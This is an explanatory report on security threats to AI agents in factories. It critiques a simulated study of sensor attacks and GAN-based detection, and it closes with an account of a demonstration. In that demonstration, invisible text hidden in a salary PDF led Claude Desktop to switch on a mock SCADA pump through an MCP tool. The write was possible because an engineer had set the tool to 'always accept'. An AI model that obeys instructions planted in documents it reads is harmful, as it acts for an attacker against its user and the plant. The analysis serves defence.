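# Cyber threats to AI agents in industrial automation: availability, integrity and confidentiality

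## AI agents in a factory and the three security properties

Industrial automation is the use of computers to run physical processes, such as holding a furnace at temperature, timing a conveyor, or opening a valve when a tank fills. For decades, small programs with fixed rules have done most of this work. Manufacturers have now begun to add AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, with little or no human input at each step. In many of these agents, the model is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to read and write language. Such an agent might read a vibration sensor, look up the machine's manual, conclude that a bearing is wearing out, and book the repair. An attacker who can alter, block or copy data at any of these steps can compromise the agent and perhaps, through it, the machine. The extent of the compromise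 depends on where the agent sits among the plant's other computers.

### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American reference on protecting OT and treats its performance, reliability and safety requirements as distinct.

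The Purdue model, which is usually used to map a plant, divides its systems into levels numbered 0 to 5. Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators that measure and act on the physical process. At Level 1, programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers, read the sensors and drive motors, valves and other equipment. Level 2 contains SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to monitor and command many controllers. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of the plant's past sensor readings and events. Levels 4 and 5 contain the business systems, which handle orders, purchases and accounts.

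AI can be used at every level, though in different forms. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), official advice that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries.

| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Data for training models |
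| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Historian and site-wide production software | Predictions of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Agents and LLMs that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

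On this account, most AI from Level 0 to Level 3 consists of predictive models, while LLMs typically stay at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the OT network. Agents fit this division less well because much of their value comes from combining an order from the business system with a machine's history from the historian, then requesting a change on the shop floor. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, describes manufacturing agents connected to scheduling software, control systems and production equipment at once. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to another program to do something, such as write a value to a controller. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, makes these connections easier to build. Plants separate the levels partly to keep problems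 in office systems from reaching the machines, and an agent connected to several levels creates a path between them.

### Fixed logic and the agent's cycle

A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats a short program, often many times a second, that reads its inputs, applies its rules and sets its outputs. Engineers often write the rules in ladder logic, a notation that resembles a wiring diagram. One rule might be to turn the burner on if the temperature is below 180 °C and the door is shut. An engineer can read the whole program and work out what it will do with any input. To make it misbehave, an attacker has to change the program, feed it false inputs or send it a command under someone else's name.

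An agent also runs in a cycle, but nobody has fully specified what happens between input and output. In Ren and colleagues' version, the agent first gathers sensor values, alarms, logs, drawings and instructions, and matches them to the right machine and period. It breaks the task into steps, weighs candidate actions and carries one out through a tool. Then it compares the outcome with what it expected and stores the experience in memory for later cycles. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from traditional software by their workflow. Programmers largely fix the workflow of a traditional system in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps at run time, based on the task and the context available to it. The choice is not strictly repeatable, since the same LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

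Some industrial agents contain no LLM. They learn control by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), usually in a simulator, and their inputs and outputs are numbers. In *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) reviewed how these agents might work with LLM agents (MARL stands for multi-agent reinforcement learning). They judge the reinforcement learning agents generally better suited to frequent coordination between machines, and would give LLMs the slower jobs of interpreting instructions and planning, with a separately assured layer of conventional control underneath. Speed is part of the reason, since most scheduling and transport tasks in manufacturing need a decision within milliseconds to seconds, and an LLM is typically about ten times too slow.

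An attacker can mislead either kind of agent with a false temperature reading, but can use a sentence planted in a maintenance log only against an agent that reads text.

### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers classify the damage from an attack by which of three properties it violates. Availability means that the system works and responds in time when the plant needs it. Integrity means that nobody has altered data, models or commands without authorization. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can obtain it.

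These definitions are much older than AI agents, and each covers some unfamiliar things when applied to an agent. Kim and colleagues say an attacker causes a loss of availability by trapping an agent in an endless loop or running up its use of a paid model. Integrity extends to the agent's memory and the results its tools return. Confidentiality also includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the keys the agent uses to log in to other systems.

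Offices usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, while factories usually reverse that order. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), course notes that summarise the NIST guide, list availability as typically the highest priority in OT. In Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, the commentator Butrimas complains that the guide's executive summary lists confidentiality first, which he takes as a sign of "IT bias at the expense of engineering".

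Money explains much of the preference. Siemens estimates, as quoted by NVIDIA (2026), that unplanned downtime costs an average large plant in the sectors surveyed $253 million a year. When Deloitte asked manufacturers about the risks of AI, 79% named disruption of operations and 51% named cybersecurity and data protection. Unplanned downtime has many causes, most of them mundane, and the Deloitte survey records what managers worry about, so neither measures attacks.

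The ranking also needs care when an attack targets the agent rather than the plant. A plant whose PLCs still work can often run for a while without its agent, though less efficiently. An agent that keeps working from false data is harder to notice than one that has stopped, and it may do more harm. To keep the process running, an engineer may therefore have to put the agent's integrity ahead of its uptime.

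Security is also different from safety. CISA uses "safety" only for physical safety, the prevention of harm to people and property, and "security" for the three properties of information. A thief who copies a recipe breaches security but injures nobody, and an authorised operator can make a dangerous change while all three properties hold. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists physical safety as a separate property because permission to act does not make an action safe.

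They add several more, of which the most distinctive is goal integrity. This means that the agent pursues its authorised objective, within its constraints, and that no adversary has redirected it. They argue that an attacker can ruin the result without altering the model, because an agent may reason correctly towards the wrong goal. Kim and colleagues propose a comparable property, contextual security, which requires that the material given to the agent stay consistent with the user's task.

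These are arguably just narrower names for integrity, since Kim and colleagues' own definition of integrity already includes protection against malicious instructions that push an agent into unintended actions. Availability, integrity and confidentiality are probably enough for deciding which property failed first. The narrower names are more useful for choosing a defence, because a falsified sensor and a redirected goal both breach integrity, but a check on the sensor will catch only the falsified sensor.

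### What autonomy, learning and communication expose

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to get in or influence it. Kim and colleagues argue that an agent's attack surface grows with its flexibility, and they trace this along seven dimensions of its design, including its memory, its tools and how far it relies on outside data. In a factory, much of the growth comes from agents making their own decisions, continuing to learn, and taking instructions from one another.

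Because an agent chooses its own steps, the text it reads can change its actions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt mention that such instructions could be placed in a sensor log or the description on a work order. The attacker does not need access to a controller or a bug in its code. Restricting the agent to a list of approved commands gives limited protection because, as Baek and colleagues point out, a series of individually permitted operations can produce a result that nobody authorised.

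A slower form of attack is poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which a model learns or the memory that an agent consults. Its effects can persist long after the attacker has lost access. A plant cannot easily respond by freezing the model and its data, because the model needs regular updates to counter drift. CISA describes drift as the loss of accuracy that occurs when production changes and incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Drift also makes poisoning somewhat harder to notice, because engineers expect an ageing machine's readings to change gradually and may accept similar changes in the model. LLM agents are exposed mostly through their memory and reference documents, since the model itself usually does not change after training.

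Attackers can also target the messages between agents. Ren and colleagues give the harmless example of a maintenance agent that reports a machine as unavailable, which leads a manufacturing agent to revise its schedule. A forged report would idle a healthy machine the same way. So would a replay attack, in which someone records genuine readings or commands and sends them again later as if they were current. Shared memory increases the risk because a false entry can reach agents that had no contact with the attacker. The effect of an attack also depends on how the agents are organized. An attacker who controls a supervising agent can influence all the agents it hands work to, and when agents pass work down a line, an error near the start travels to the end.

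The evidence for these three routes is uneven. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released code, data or other materials. Those attacks mainly target reasoning, memory and tools, usually in a single agent. At least in this sample, concern about groups of agents rests more on argument and less on experiments.

### An invented example: the agent and the oven

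In this invented example, a factory coats steel brackets with powder and cures the coating in a gas oven. A PLC uses fixed logic to hold the oven at a target temperature. A separate safety interlock, with its own thermometer, cuts the gas at 230 °C. An LLM agent chooses the target, aiming to cure every bracket properly with as little gas as possible. The PLC accepts any target from 170 °C to 210 °C.

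At ten o'clock the agent observes the process by fetching the last hour of oven temperatures from the historian, reading the day's orders and opening a shift note in which a technician has written that the next brackets are thicker than usual. The oven has been running at 180 °C. An intruder might compromise integrity through false data injection, which means replacing or altering sensor readings before they reach the system that relies on them, or by adding a line to the shift note that tells the agent to use the highest temperature it can. Availability can fail if the intruder floods the historian with requests and the readings arrive too late to be useful.

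To decide the oven temperature, the agent then sends the readings, the orders and the note to a model on a supplier's server. The model returns a proposed temperature of 190 °C, because thick steel takes longer to heat. Everything in the request leaves the factory, including the curing recipe and the customer's order volumes. Someone who copies it breaches confidentiality without any visible effect on the oven. If the server doesn't respond, the agent can't propose a temperature, so the PLC stays at 180 °C and the thick brackets may come out soft.

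The agent makes a tool call that writes the value 190 to the PLC. The PLC checks that the value is within its range and adjusts the burner. An attacker who had stolen the agent's login could also write a value, and the PLC could not distinguish it from one the agent wrote. The theft of the login, a breach of confidentiality, would then have led to a breach of integrity.

Last, the agent remembers. An inspection camera passes the batch, and the agent stores a note that 190 °C suits thick brackets.

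Now suppose the intruder lowers every reading in the historian by ten degrees without touching the PLC. The agent sees 170 °C when the true temperature is 180 °C, concludes that the oven runs cold and requests 200 °C, which makes the coating brittle. The interlock correctly does nothing because 200 °C endangers nobody, and the PLC accepts the request because it is within range. When the camera rejects the batch, the supervisor stops the line to look for the cause, so the integrity failure leads to a loss of availability. If the agent has stored the conclusion that this oven needs an extra ten degrees, the error will persist after the historian is repaired.

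Real designs keep the same kind of safeguard. In the architecture of Ren and colleagues, commands that affect a physical process remain subject to the equipment's control logic and safety interlocks. These controls limit the harm an agent can do, but they give no warning when it goes wrong within those limits, and such failures would cause most of the scrap and wasted gas.

### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

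AI agents were running real industrial equipment by then, but the best-documented case involves no LLM. In October 2025 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. It reported that the process used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the unwanted gases, and about 5% less power. These are the company's own early results, released while the detailed evaluation was still under way. The deployment does show that agents had reached the control levels of a working plant, well below the business networks where CISA expects most of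 them to be.

Most LLM agents were further from the machinery. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive found that most American manufacturers were still at an early stage in 2026 and that predictive maintenance was the strongest use. One engineer it interviewed described a "semiautomatic human-in-the-loop state", in which people still validate decisions whenever something unplanned comes up. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) describes a more advanced site, where AI ranged from long-established machine learning to new agentic systems. NVIDIA was offering developers a blueprint for teams of agents that investigate production problems such as a failed circuit board.

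Headline adoption figures are a poor measure of how widely factories use AI agents. Rockwell Automation, which sells such systems, puts the share of operations "augmented with AI" in 2026 at more than a third, but that covers AI of every kind. Manufacturing Dive cites a Deloitte finding that 87% of manufacturers had launched a generative AI pilot, but a pilot may be no more than a chatbot for troubleshooting. The same article reports a Gartner projection that companies could abandon more than 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027.

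Published research on LLM agents in manufacturing has largely been done in simulation. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a modular factory in which LLM agents do all the production planning and coordination between modules. Its design with a central orchestrator solved 87% of tasks on average, but only in a simulator without the sensor noise and communication delays of real hardware. The paper also suggests a more cautious approach, in which the agents write and test a production program in simulation and an engineer approves it before it runs on the machines. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that experiments on physical hardware are slow and take a lot of setting up, which is one reason researchers rely on simulators.

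Bahrpeyma and Reichelt's review, whose search ran to August 2026, counted nine studies, none of them on a physical shop floor. Eight stayed in simulation, though some of these used general benchmarks or an energy-trading model instead of a simulated factory. The ninth used small tabletop robots for a task unrelated to manufacturing. The reviewers' description of all nine as using a manufacturing simulator is therefore a little loose. They don't claim to have found every study and warn that unpublished industrial systems may be missing, so the count describes the literature and not what companies run in private.

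The quality of the evidence is also a problem. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) notes that many studies of manufacturing agents report a single curated demonstration, with no systematic comparison across models or repeated runs. It names one exception, which repeated its comparisons on a physical testbed. Industry had also taken up the question by December 2026, when a conference in Beijing held a forum on how industrial agents work together and how to test their reliability, according to CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026).

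Security had received even less attention. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt found that none of the manufacturing studies they reviewed reported a formal safety check on the LLM's output before the system acted on it, and that none had considered prompt injection.

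## A simulated factory under four attacks

Shrestha, Banda and colleagues (2025) tried to fill part of that gap in *Investigation of Cybersecurity Bottlenecks of AI Agents in Industrial Automation*. They simulated a small factory, put LLM agents in charge of its sensor readings, and attacked it in four ways, with and without a program to detect the attacks. The experiment is simple and the write-up is careless in places, but the study is a useful first case because it runs several attacks against the same agents and scores a defence with standard measures.

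### The review behind the experiment

The study began with a literature review. A search of four academic databases returned 339 records, 213 of them from SpringerLink. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 224, and screening cut these to 61. Excluding another 15, mostly because they had no direct link to industry, left 46.

Only four of the 46 papers had a strong focus on agentic AI, and about half discussed cybersecurity in depth. The breakdown is muddled, because the sentence that gives the figure of four also counts 20 papers with a "strong focus" on an unspecified subject, and its categories add up to 47. Since few papers were about AI agents, much of the evidence came from neighbouring subjects, such as control theory and industrial wireless networks, and the authors had to apply it to AI agents by analogy.

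They sorted the weaknesses they found into four groups, concerning data, models, communication and the system as a whole, and used these to design the attacks. They also stressed prompt injection in the review and mention trying it in the simulation, but they report no result.

### The factory and its agents

The simulated factory had sensors for temperature, pressure, vibration and humidity. The researchers set baseline values for normal operation and fed the readings to agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. They built the system twice, once with CrewAI and once with LangFlow. CrewAI is an open-source framework in which a developer gives each agent a role, a goal and a set of tools. LangFlow provides a drag-and-drop editor for linking prompts and models, and is used mainly for chatbots.

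The CrewAI version had five agents, an input node and an output node. A monitoring agent processed the readings, and a response agent, standing in for a PLC, acted when a value crossed its limit. A third agent generated the attacks, a fourth ran the detector, and a fifth compared the system's behaviour before, during and after each attack. Because the attacks came from one of the system's own agents, the experiment simulated an intruder who could already reach the data. It did not cover how the intruder got in, or security flaws in CrewAI and LangFlow.

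The LangFlow version had four nodes in sequence: sensor input, prompt, LLM and a display for the decision. The visual editor proved too limited, so the implementation was moved to Python, though it still used some of LangFlow's libraries. The results reported for LangFlow therefore come largely from custom code, which makes the comparison between the two frameworks hard to interpret.

The order in which the detector and the LLM saw the data also matters. As Shrestha and colleagues describe the full system, the detector examined the readings first. When it found an anomaly, the system passed the readings to the LLM and asked it to summarise conditions, judge whether they were normal, and act. The LLM could therefore explain an alarm, or perhaps overrule one, but it could not catch an attack that the detector had missed.

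The simulation also had no underlying physical process, so an agent's shutdown order had no effect on temperature or pressure. The experiment can show whether software detected an attack, but not how much scrap, damage or lost production would have followed.

### The four attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a system with traffic until it can no longer function. The researchers used the distributed form (DDoS), in which the traffic comes from many machines at once. They flooded the agents' nodes with malicious requests and report that the system crashed or stopped responding.

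The simulated false data injection included fake pressure drops, odd vibration patterns and temperature spikes. *MAD-GAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes similar attacks on real equipment at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working treatment plant built for research. In one, the attacker changed the reported water level in a tank from 800 mm to 200 mm. The PLC stopped a pump in response to the apparent shortage, and the output of treated water fell below its normal 5 gallons a minute. In a companion testbed for water distribution, changing a level reading from 76% to 10% made the controller switch on an intake pump and close off the supply to the next stage. One set of tanks headed for overflow while another ran dry. In both cases the false reading misled an ordinary PLC, with no AI agent involved.

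In the paper's example of a replay attack, an attacker resends an old, safe temperature reading to hide overheating. The reading is real but out of date, so a check on its range will pass it.

Adversarial inputs contain changes calculated to make a particular model err. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a few altered pixels that make a vision system take an unsafe state for a safe one, but their simulated factory had no camera. Its input was four streams of numbers, so an adversarial input there is an altered reading, which looks the same on the wire as false data injection. The two attacks differ in how the attacker picks the number. Someone injecting false data wants the plant to appear to be in a particular state, such as having an empty tank, whereas someone crafting an adversarial input looks for a value that falls on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. Shrestha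 and colleagues do not explain how they calculated their adversarial readings, so it is unclear whether the two attacks really differed in practice.

### How a GAN detects anomalies

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ. The approach suits factories because they have plenty of normal data and very few recorded attacks. The study's detector uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other.

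The generator turns random numbers into fake sensor readings. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and fake readings and gives each a score D between 0 and 1, where 1 means "certainly real". In the standard version, which Li and colleagues use, both networks are trained on one quantity:

V = average of log D(real reading) + average of log(1 − D(fake reading))

Training adjusts the discriminator to increase V by scoring real readings near 1 and fakes near 0, and adjusts the generator to decrease V by producing fakes that score as real. Early in training, a fake might combine a cold oven with a wide-open gas valve, which the discriminator easily rejects. As the fakes improve, the discriminator has to learn subtler regularities in the real data, such as how fast the temperature normally follows the valve.

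*Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 survey, describes two ways to use a trained GAN as a detector. The first measures how closely the generator can reproduce a new reading and treats a large error as suspicious. The second discards the generator and uses the discriminator's score. Shrestha and colleagues used the discriminator, trained only on normal sensor data. Li and colleagues combined both methods and applied them to windows of 30 to 300 consecutive readings from all the sensors together. Windows should help against replay attacks in particular, because a value that is normal by itself may still be inconsistent with the readings around it. A more careful attacker can choose false readings that also pass a physical consistency check.

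However, a discriminator is trained without attack data and learns only to separate normal data from its own generator's output. Kailasanathan, Clements and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantum enhanced ensemble GANs for anomaly detection in continuous biomanufacturing* that this usually makes a single discriminator too narrow. They trained many GANs for a simulated drug-making process and raised an alarm if any one discriminator flagged an anomaly. Increasing the number of conventional GANs from 30 to 60 raised their detection score from 0.28 to 0.35, on a scale where guessing scores 0.125 and perfect detection scores 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues describe a "streamlined" GAN with one discriminator.

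Turning the score into a decision also requires a threshold. Kailasanathan and colleagues set theirs using the scores of normal data, flagging anything more extreme than a chosen fraction of them. Shrestha and colleagues do not report how they set theirs, which is an important omission.

### Three phases

In the first phase the factory ran normally, and the detector passed every reading, for an accuracy of 100%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored the same, and the authors rightly caution against reading much into the figure.

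In the second phase, the researchers attacked the agents with the detector switched off. Neither version detected any of the attacks, and the LLM treated the manipulated data as normal. This is a little odd, because the response agent was supposed to act whenever a reading crossed its limit, and a temperature spike should have done so. Perhaps the injected values stayed within the limits, or perhaps a shutdown was not counted as a detection. The result is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because it concerns one small model with a short prompt, and no model could recognise a replayed temperature from the number alone.

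The third phase repeated the attacks with the detector on. An alarm during an attack is a true positive, and an alarm on normal data is a false positive. A missed attack is a false negative, and normal data that raises no alarm is a true negative.

| Measure | How to calculate it | CrewAI | LangFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Attacks caught, divided by all attacks | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Precision | Attacks caught, divided by all alarms | 1.00 | 1.00 |
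| False-positive rate | False alarms, divided by all normal readings | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts, divided by all verdicts | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall, divided by their sum | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AUC | Chance that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random normal reading | 0.95 | 0.88 |

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every attack scores higher than every normal reading.

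A precision of 1.00 means that every alarm was justified, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed. Shrestha and colleagues infer from it at one point that the GAN detected all the attacks, and they write in their conclusion that it detected most of them. Both statements contradict their own table, which shows that the GAN missed half the attacks in CrewAI and more than half in LangFlow. Elsewhere they warn that the lack of false alarms could mislead when recall is this low.

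### Working backwards from the rates

Neither the text nor the tables give the number of attacks or normal readings, but the rates narrow the possibilities. Since there were no false alarms, the only counts that matter are attacks caught, attacks missed, and normal readings passed.

LangFlow's recall of 0.43 fits three attacks caught out of seven. If n is the number of normal readings, an accuracy of 0.60 requires (3 + n) / (7 + n) = 0.60, so n = 3. The smallest test that fits has ten events, with three attacks caught, four missed and three normal readings passed. Any multiple of these numbers also fits. CrewAI's figures fit equal numbers of attacks caught, attacks missed and normal readings passed. One of each would match its recall and accuracy, but not its AUC of 0.95, which comes from comparing every attack with every normal reading. Two attacks and one normal reading allow only two comparisons,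 too few to yield 0.95. The smallest test that fits all of CrewAI's figures has four of each, or twelve events.

The real test may have been much larger, in which case rounding also allows slightly different proportions. But if it was near the minimum size, the frameworks differ by about one attack. Had the LangFlow version caught four of its seven attacks instead of three, its recall would have been 0.57, higher than CrewAI's. The authors attribute CrewAI's lead to its division of labour among specialised agents. That is possible, but the discriminator raised the alarms, and it isn't obvious why dividing the work among agents would change the score the discriminator gives a reading.

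The two versions also faced different mixtures of events. Attacks made up about two thirds of the events in CrewAI's test and seven tenths in LangFlow's, a difference that ordinary rounding can't explain. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both were tested under comparable conditions. Seven attacks also don't divide evenly among four kinds, though 28 would. The paper gives no breakdown by kind, so a reader can't tell whether the detector caught, say, every flood and missed every replay. It does say that false data and replayed readings can get past a weakly configured GAN.

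Accuracy is nearly useless here because most of the test events were attacks. A detector that flagged every event as an attack would have scored 0.67 on the CrewAI test, the same as the GAN, and 0.70 on the LangFlow test, higher than the GAN.

Unlike the test, real plants operate normally almost all the time, so the false-positive rate becomes critical. The detector passed all three normal readings, but three are too few to estimate that rate well. A detector that wrongly flags one normal reading in five would still pass three in a row about half the time. In a plant that checks its readings once a second, even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would mean 432 false alarms a day.

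### Good ranking, poor alarms

The most informative result is the combination of high AUC and low recall. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks events. *SAGEGAN*, a 2026 paper on a GAN detector for malware, states that AUC is calculated from the continuous scores and that the chosen threshold has no effect on it. Recall does depend on the threshold. If attacks mostly score as more suspicious than normal readings but the detector still misses half of them, the most likely fault is a threshold set too high.

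The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the discriminator scored the attacks it missed. With no false alarms, every attack it caught must have scored higher than every normal reading. In CrewAI it caught half the attacks, so the missed half must have scored higher than normal readings about 90% of the time to give an overall AUC of 0.95 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95). The same calculation for LangFlow gives about 79%. This assumes that AUC and recall cover the same events. If they do, the discriminator scored most of the missed attacks as unusual, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

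The paper instead attributes the low recall to small manipulations that imitated normal readings. Some attacks must have done this, or the AUC would have been 1. But that explanation implies a need for a better detector, while adjusting the existing one might have caught many of the missed attacks with little effort. The number of false alarms this would have caused cannot be determined without the individual scores.

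The same pattern appears in data from physical testbeds. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five detectors for industrial control systems on three datasets, measuring the quality of their scores separately from the quality of their alarms. One scoring method had an AUC of 0.842, but with a threshold set to allow about 0.5% false alarms, it caught only 38.4% of attack moments. Another detector ranked attacks reasonably well (AUC 0.836), but its original threshold flagged roughly 80% of normal moments because the plant's normal behaviour had shifted since training. A threshold that adjusted to recent data cut the false alarms to 3.3% and still caught 71.1% of attack moments. Shi and colleagues concluded that this detector's problem was mainly the threshold, but cautioned that a good ranking does not rule out faults elsewhere.

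Lowering a threshold causes more false alarms, and the results of Li and colleagues on the water-treatment plant show this trade-off. When selected for precision, their GAN method reached 99.99% precision with 54.80% recall, much like the results from the simulated factory. When selected for recall, it caught 99.98% of attack readings, but its precision was 12.20%. They consider this acceptable in security work, where a missed intrusion does more harm than a false alarm. But attacks made up only about 12% of the test data, so the detector was flagging some 98% of all readings, which makes it useless to an operator. Their best compromise had a precision of 98.97% and a recall of 63.74%, so even on a much larger dataset it missed more than a third of attack readings.

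The right threshold depends on what an alarm does. If it prompts an engineer to check a gauge, the plant can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. If it stops the line automatically, as it might when an agent is told to act on its own, each false alarm slightly reduces availability.

### Which properties the attacks tested

None of the four attacks targets confidentiality, although Shrestha and colleagues justify their choice by saying that the four together reflect availability, integrity and confidentiality. Denial of service attacks availability. False data, replayed readings and adversarial inputs all attack integrity, because each makes the agent base its decisions on data that misrepresent the plant.

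A summary table in the paper spreads the attacks more evenly across the three categories. It lists replay under availability, although the paper defines it as an attack that degrades the integrity and freshness of data. It lists adversarial attacks under confidentiality, next to model inversion, which means reconstructing private training data from a model's answers. There is some justification for this, since an attacker often has to study or steal a model before calculating inputs that fool it. In the simulation, though, the adversarial attack altered readings without extracting any data.

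Confidentiality is breached only at the start of a replay attack, when the attacker records the traffic. In a real plant, it would be the first property to fail, and the breach could be serious in itself because a few weeks of temperatures and pressures may reveal a recipe. The experiment did not measure this loss, as none of its seven metrics covers copied data.

The paper measures availability hardly any better. It reports that flooding seriously impaired the system and that delays affected how quickly it detected and responded to attacks, but it gives no response times or downtime. All its figures concern whether the detector classified events correctly.

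They acknowledge that the review covered four databases and only English-language papers, and that the simulation used two frameworks, one LLM and one type of detector. They recommend repeating the work with real data in real industrial settings. They also note that the GAN could mistake genuine overheating for an attack and would need retraining as normal conditions drift. They still describe their results as in line with the best published detectors, one of which had an accuracy above 97%, but recall of 0.50 and 0.43 does not support that claim.

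### STRIDE and the proposed remedies

The authors organised the threats using STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft introduced in an internal memo, *The Threats To Our Products*, for use while a product is being designed. The name stands for six kinds of threat, each of which violates a security property. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* adds three properties to confidentiality, integrity and availability: authentication (knowing who someone is), authorization (letting people do only what they have permission to do) and non-repudiation (preventing people from later denying what they did).

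| STRIDE threat | Property violated | Threat to the factory agents | Remedy the authors propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Fake sensor data sent to the LLM agents | Validate signatures on inputs; have prompts require a check of the source |
| Tampering | Integrity | Adversarial changes to sensor readings | Anomaly detection, such as the GAN |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Agents' actions missing from the records | Timestamped logs with each agent's identity and decisions |
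| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposure of operational data | End-to-end encryption between agents |
| Denial of service | Availability | Floods of malicious requests | Rate limits; GAN filters on the inputs |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A malicious user alters task prompts or gains control | Restrict each agent to its role; check the task flow with fixed rules |

The paper tests only one of these remedies, anomaly detection. The others are standard and mostly sensible, but prompting an LLM to verify its sources is weak because it relies on the component that the attacker is trying to fool. Ordinary code can instead check a digital signature before the data reaches the LLM.

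Researchers disagree about how well STRIDE suits AI agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE treats a system's design as static and so works poorly for agents whose behaviour changes, for instance when someone poisons their memory. It uses the MAESTRO framework, which divides an agent into seven layers. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but widens them, so that tampering includes contaminating training data and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). The STRIDE-AI approach seems adequate for the simulated factory, where the agents kept the same roles throughout and the attacks came through familiar channels.

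A more practical problem is that the paper's table has no separate row for replay, one of the four attacks. Signatures don't stop replay because the recorded message carries a valid signature, and encryption alone doesn't stop it because an attacker can resend a message without being able to read it. The summary table proposes redundancy, rate limits and adaptive anomaly detection, but a single stale reading doesn't exceed a rate limit and may look normal to a detector. The usual remedy is simpler than any of these. The sensor includes a timestamp or a running number in each signed message, and the receiver rejects any message that is too old or that it has already seen.

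## A hidden instruction in a document that starts a pump

The attacks on the simulated factory blocked or falsified numbers. An agent built on an LLM also reads text, so an attacker can try to give it instructions. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, published in July 2025 by the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet, demonstrated that an instruction hidden in a PDF about a salary could start a pump when an office assistant read the file.

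The blogger had downloaded an open-source MCP server that connects AI assistants to WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA system. The server let an assistant read and write tags, the named values that store data such as a tank's level or whether a pump is running. The blogger used Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a simple mock-up of WinCC instead of a real plant.

In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant for SCADA work and for everyday jobs such as summarising e-mail. A routine message arrives with a PDF attached, and the engineer asks for a summary. A human reader sees only a request for a salary review, but the file also contains an instruction to switch on the pump, written in text that is invisible on the page but still reaches the model. Claude summarised the salary request as normal and also made a tool call that set the pump's tag to "on".

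The damaged machines and serious disruption described in the post are fictional, since the mock-up had no machinery. The post also gives no count of failed attempts, so the demonstration shows that this combination of parts can go wrong, but not how often.

### From the PDF to the pump

The attacker in this scenario needs only an e-mail address. The attack is possible because an LLM receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the contents of the PDF as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different weight, but nothing strictly prevents a sentence in the PDF from determining the next action. A PLC keeps its program and its inputs apart, so a temperature reading can't become part of the program. In a later experiment, veganmosfet printed the exact text that a small model received. The software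 had put a tool call's result inside a block marked as the user's turn, with only a tag to set it apart.

The assistant acted on the SCADA system through MCP. An MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs, and the assistant's host program adds this list to the text that the model reads. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request. The host program passes the request to the server, which writes the value to the SCADA system. The host program then adds the result to the model's text. In the demonstration, every component after the model worked as designed. The server received a well-formed request from a program that had permission to send it, so veganmosfet found no bug in the server.

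The only remaining check outside the model was the host program's ability to ask the engineer to approve the write. But the engineer had earlier clicked "always accept" for requests of this kind because of approval fatigue. When a program asks too often, people stop reading the questions or switch them off. The permission applied to the tool regardless of the task, so a click made during genuine SCADA work also covered a write in the middle of an e-mail summary.

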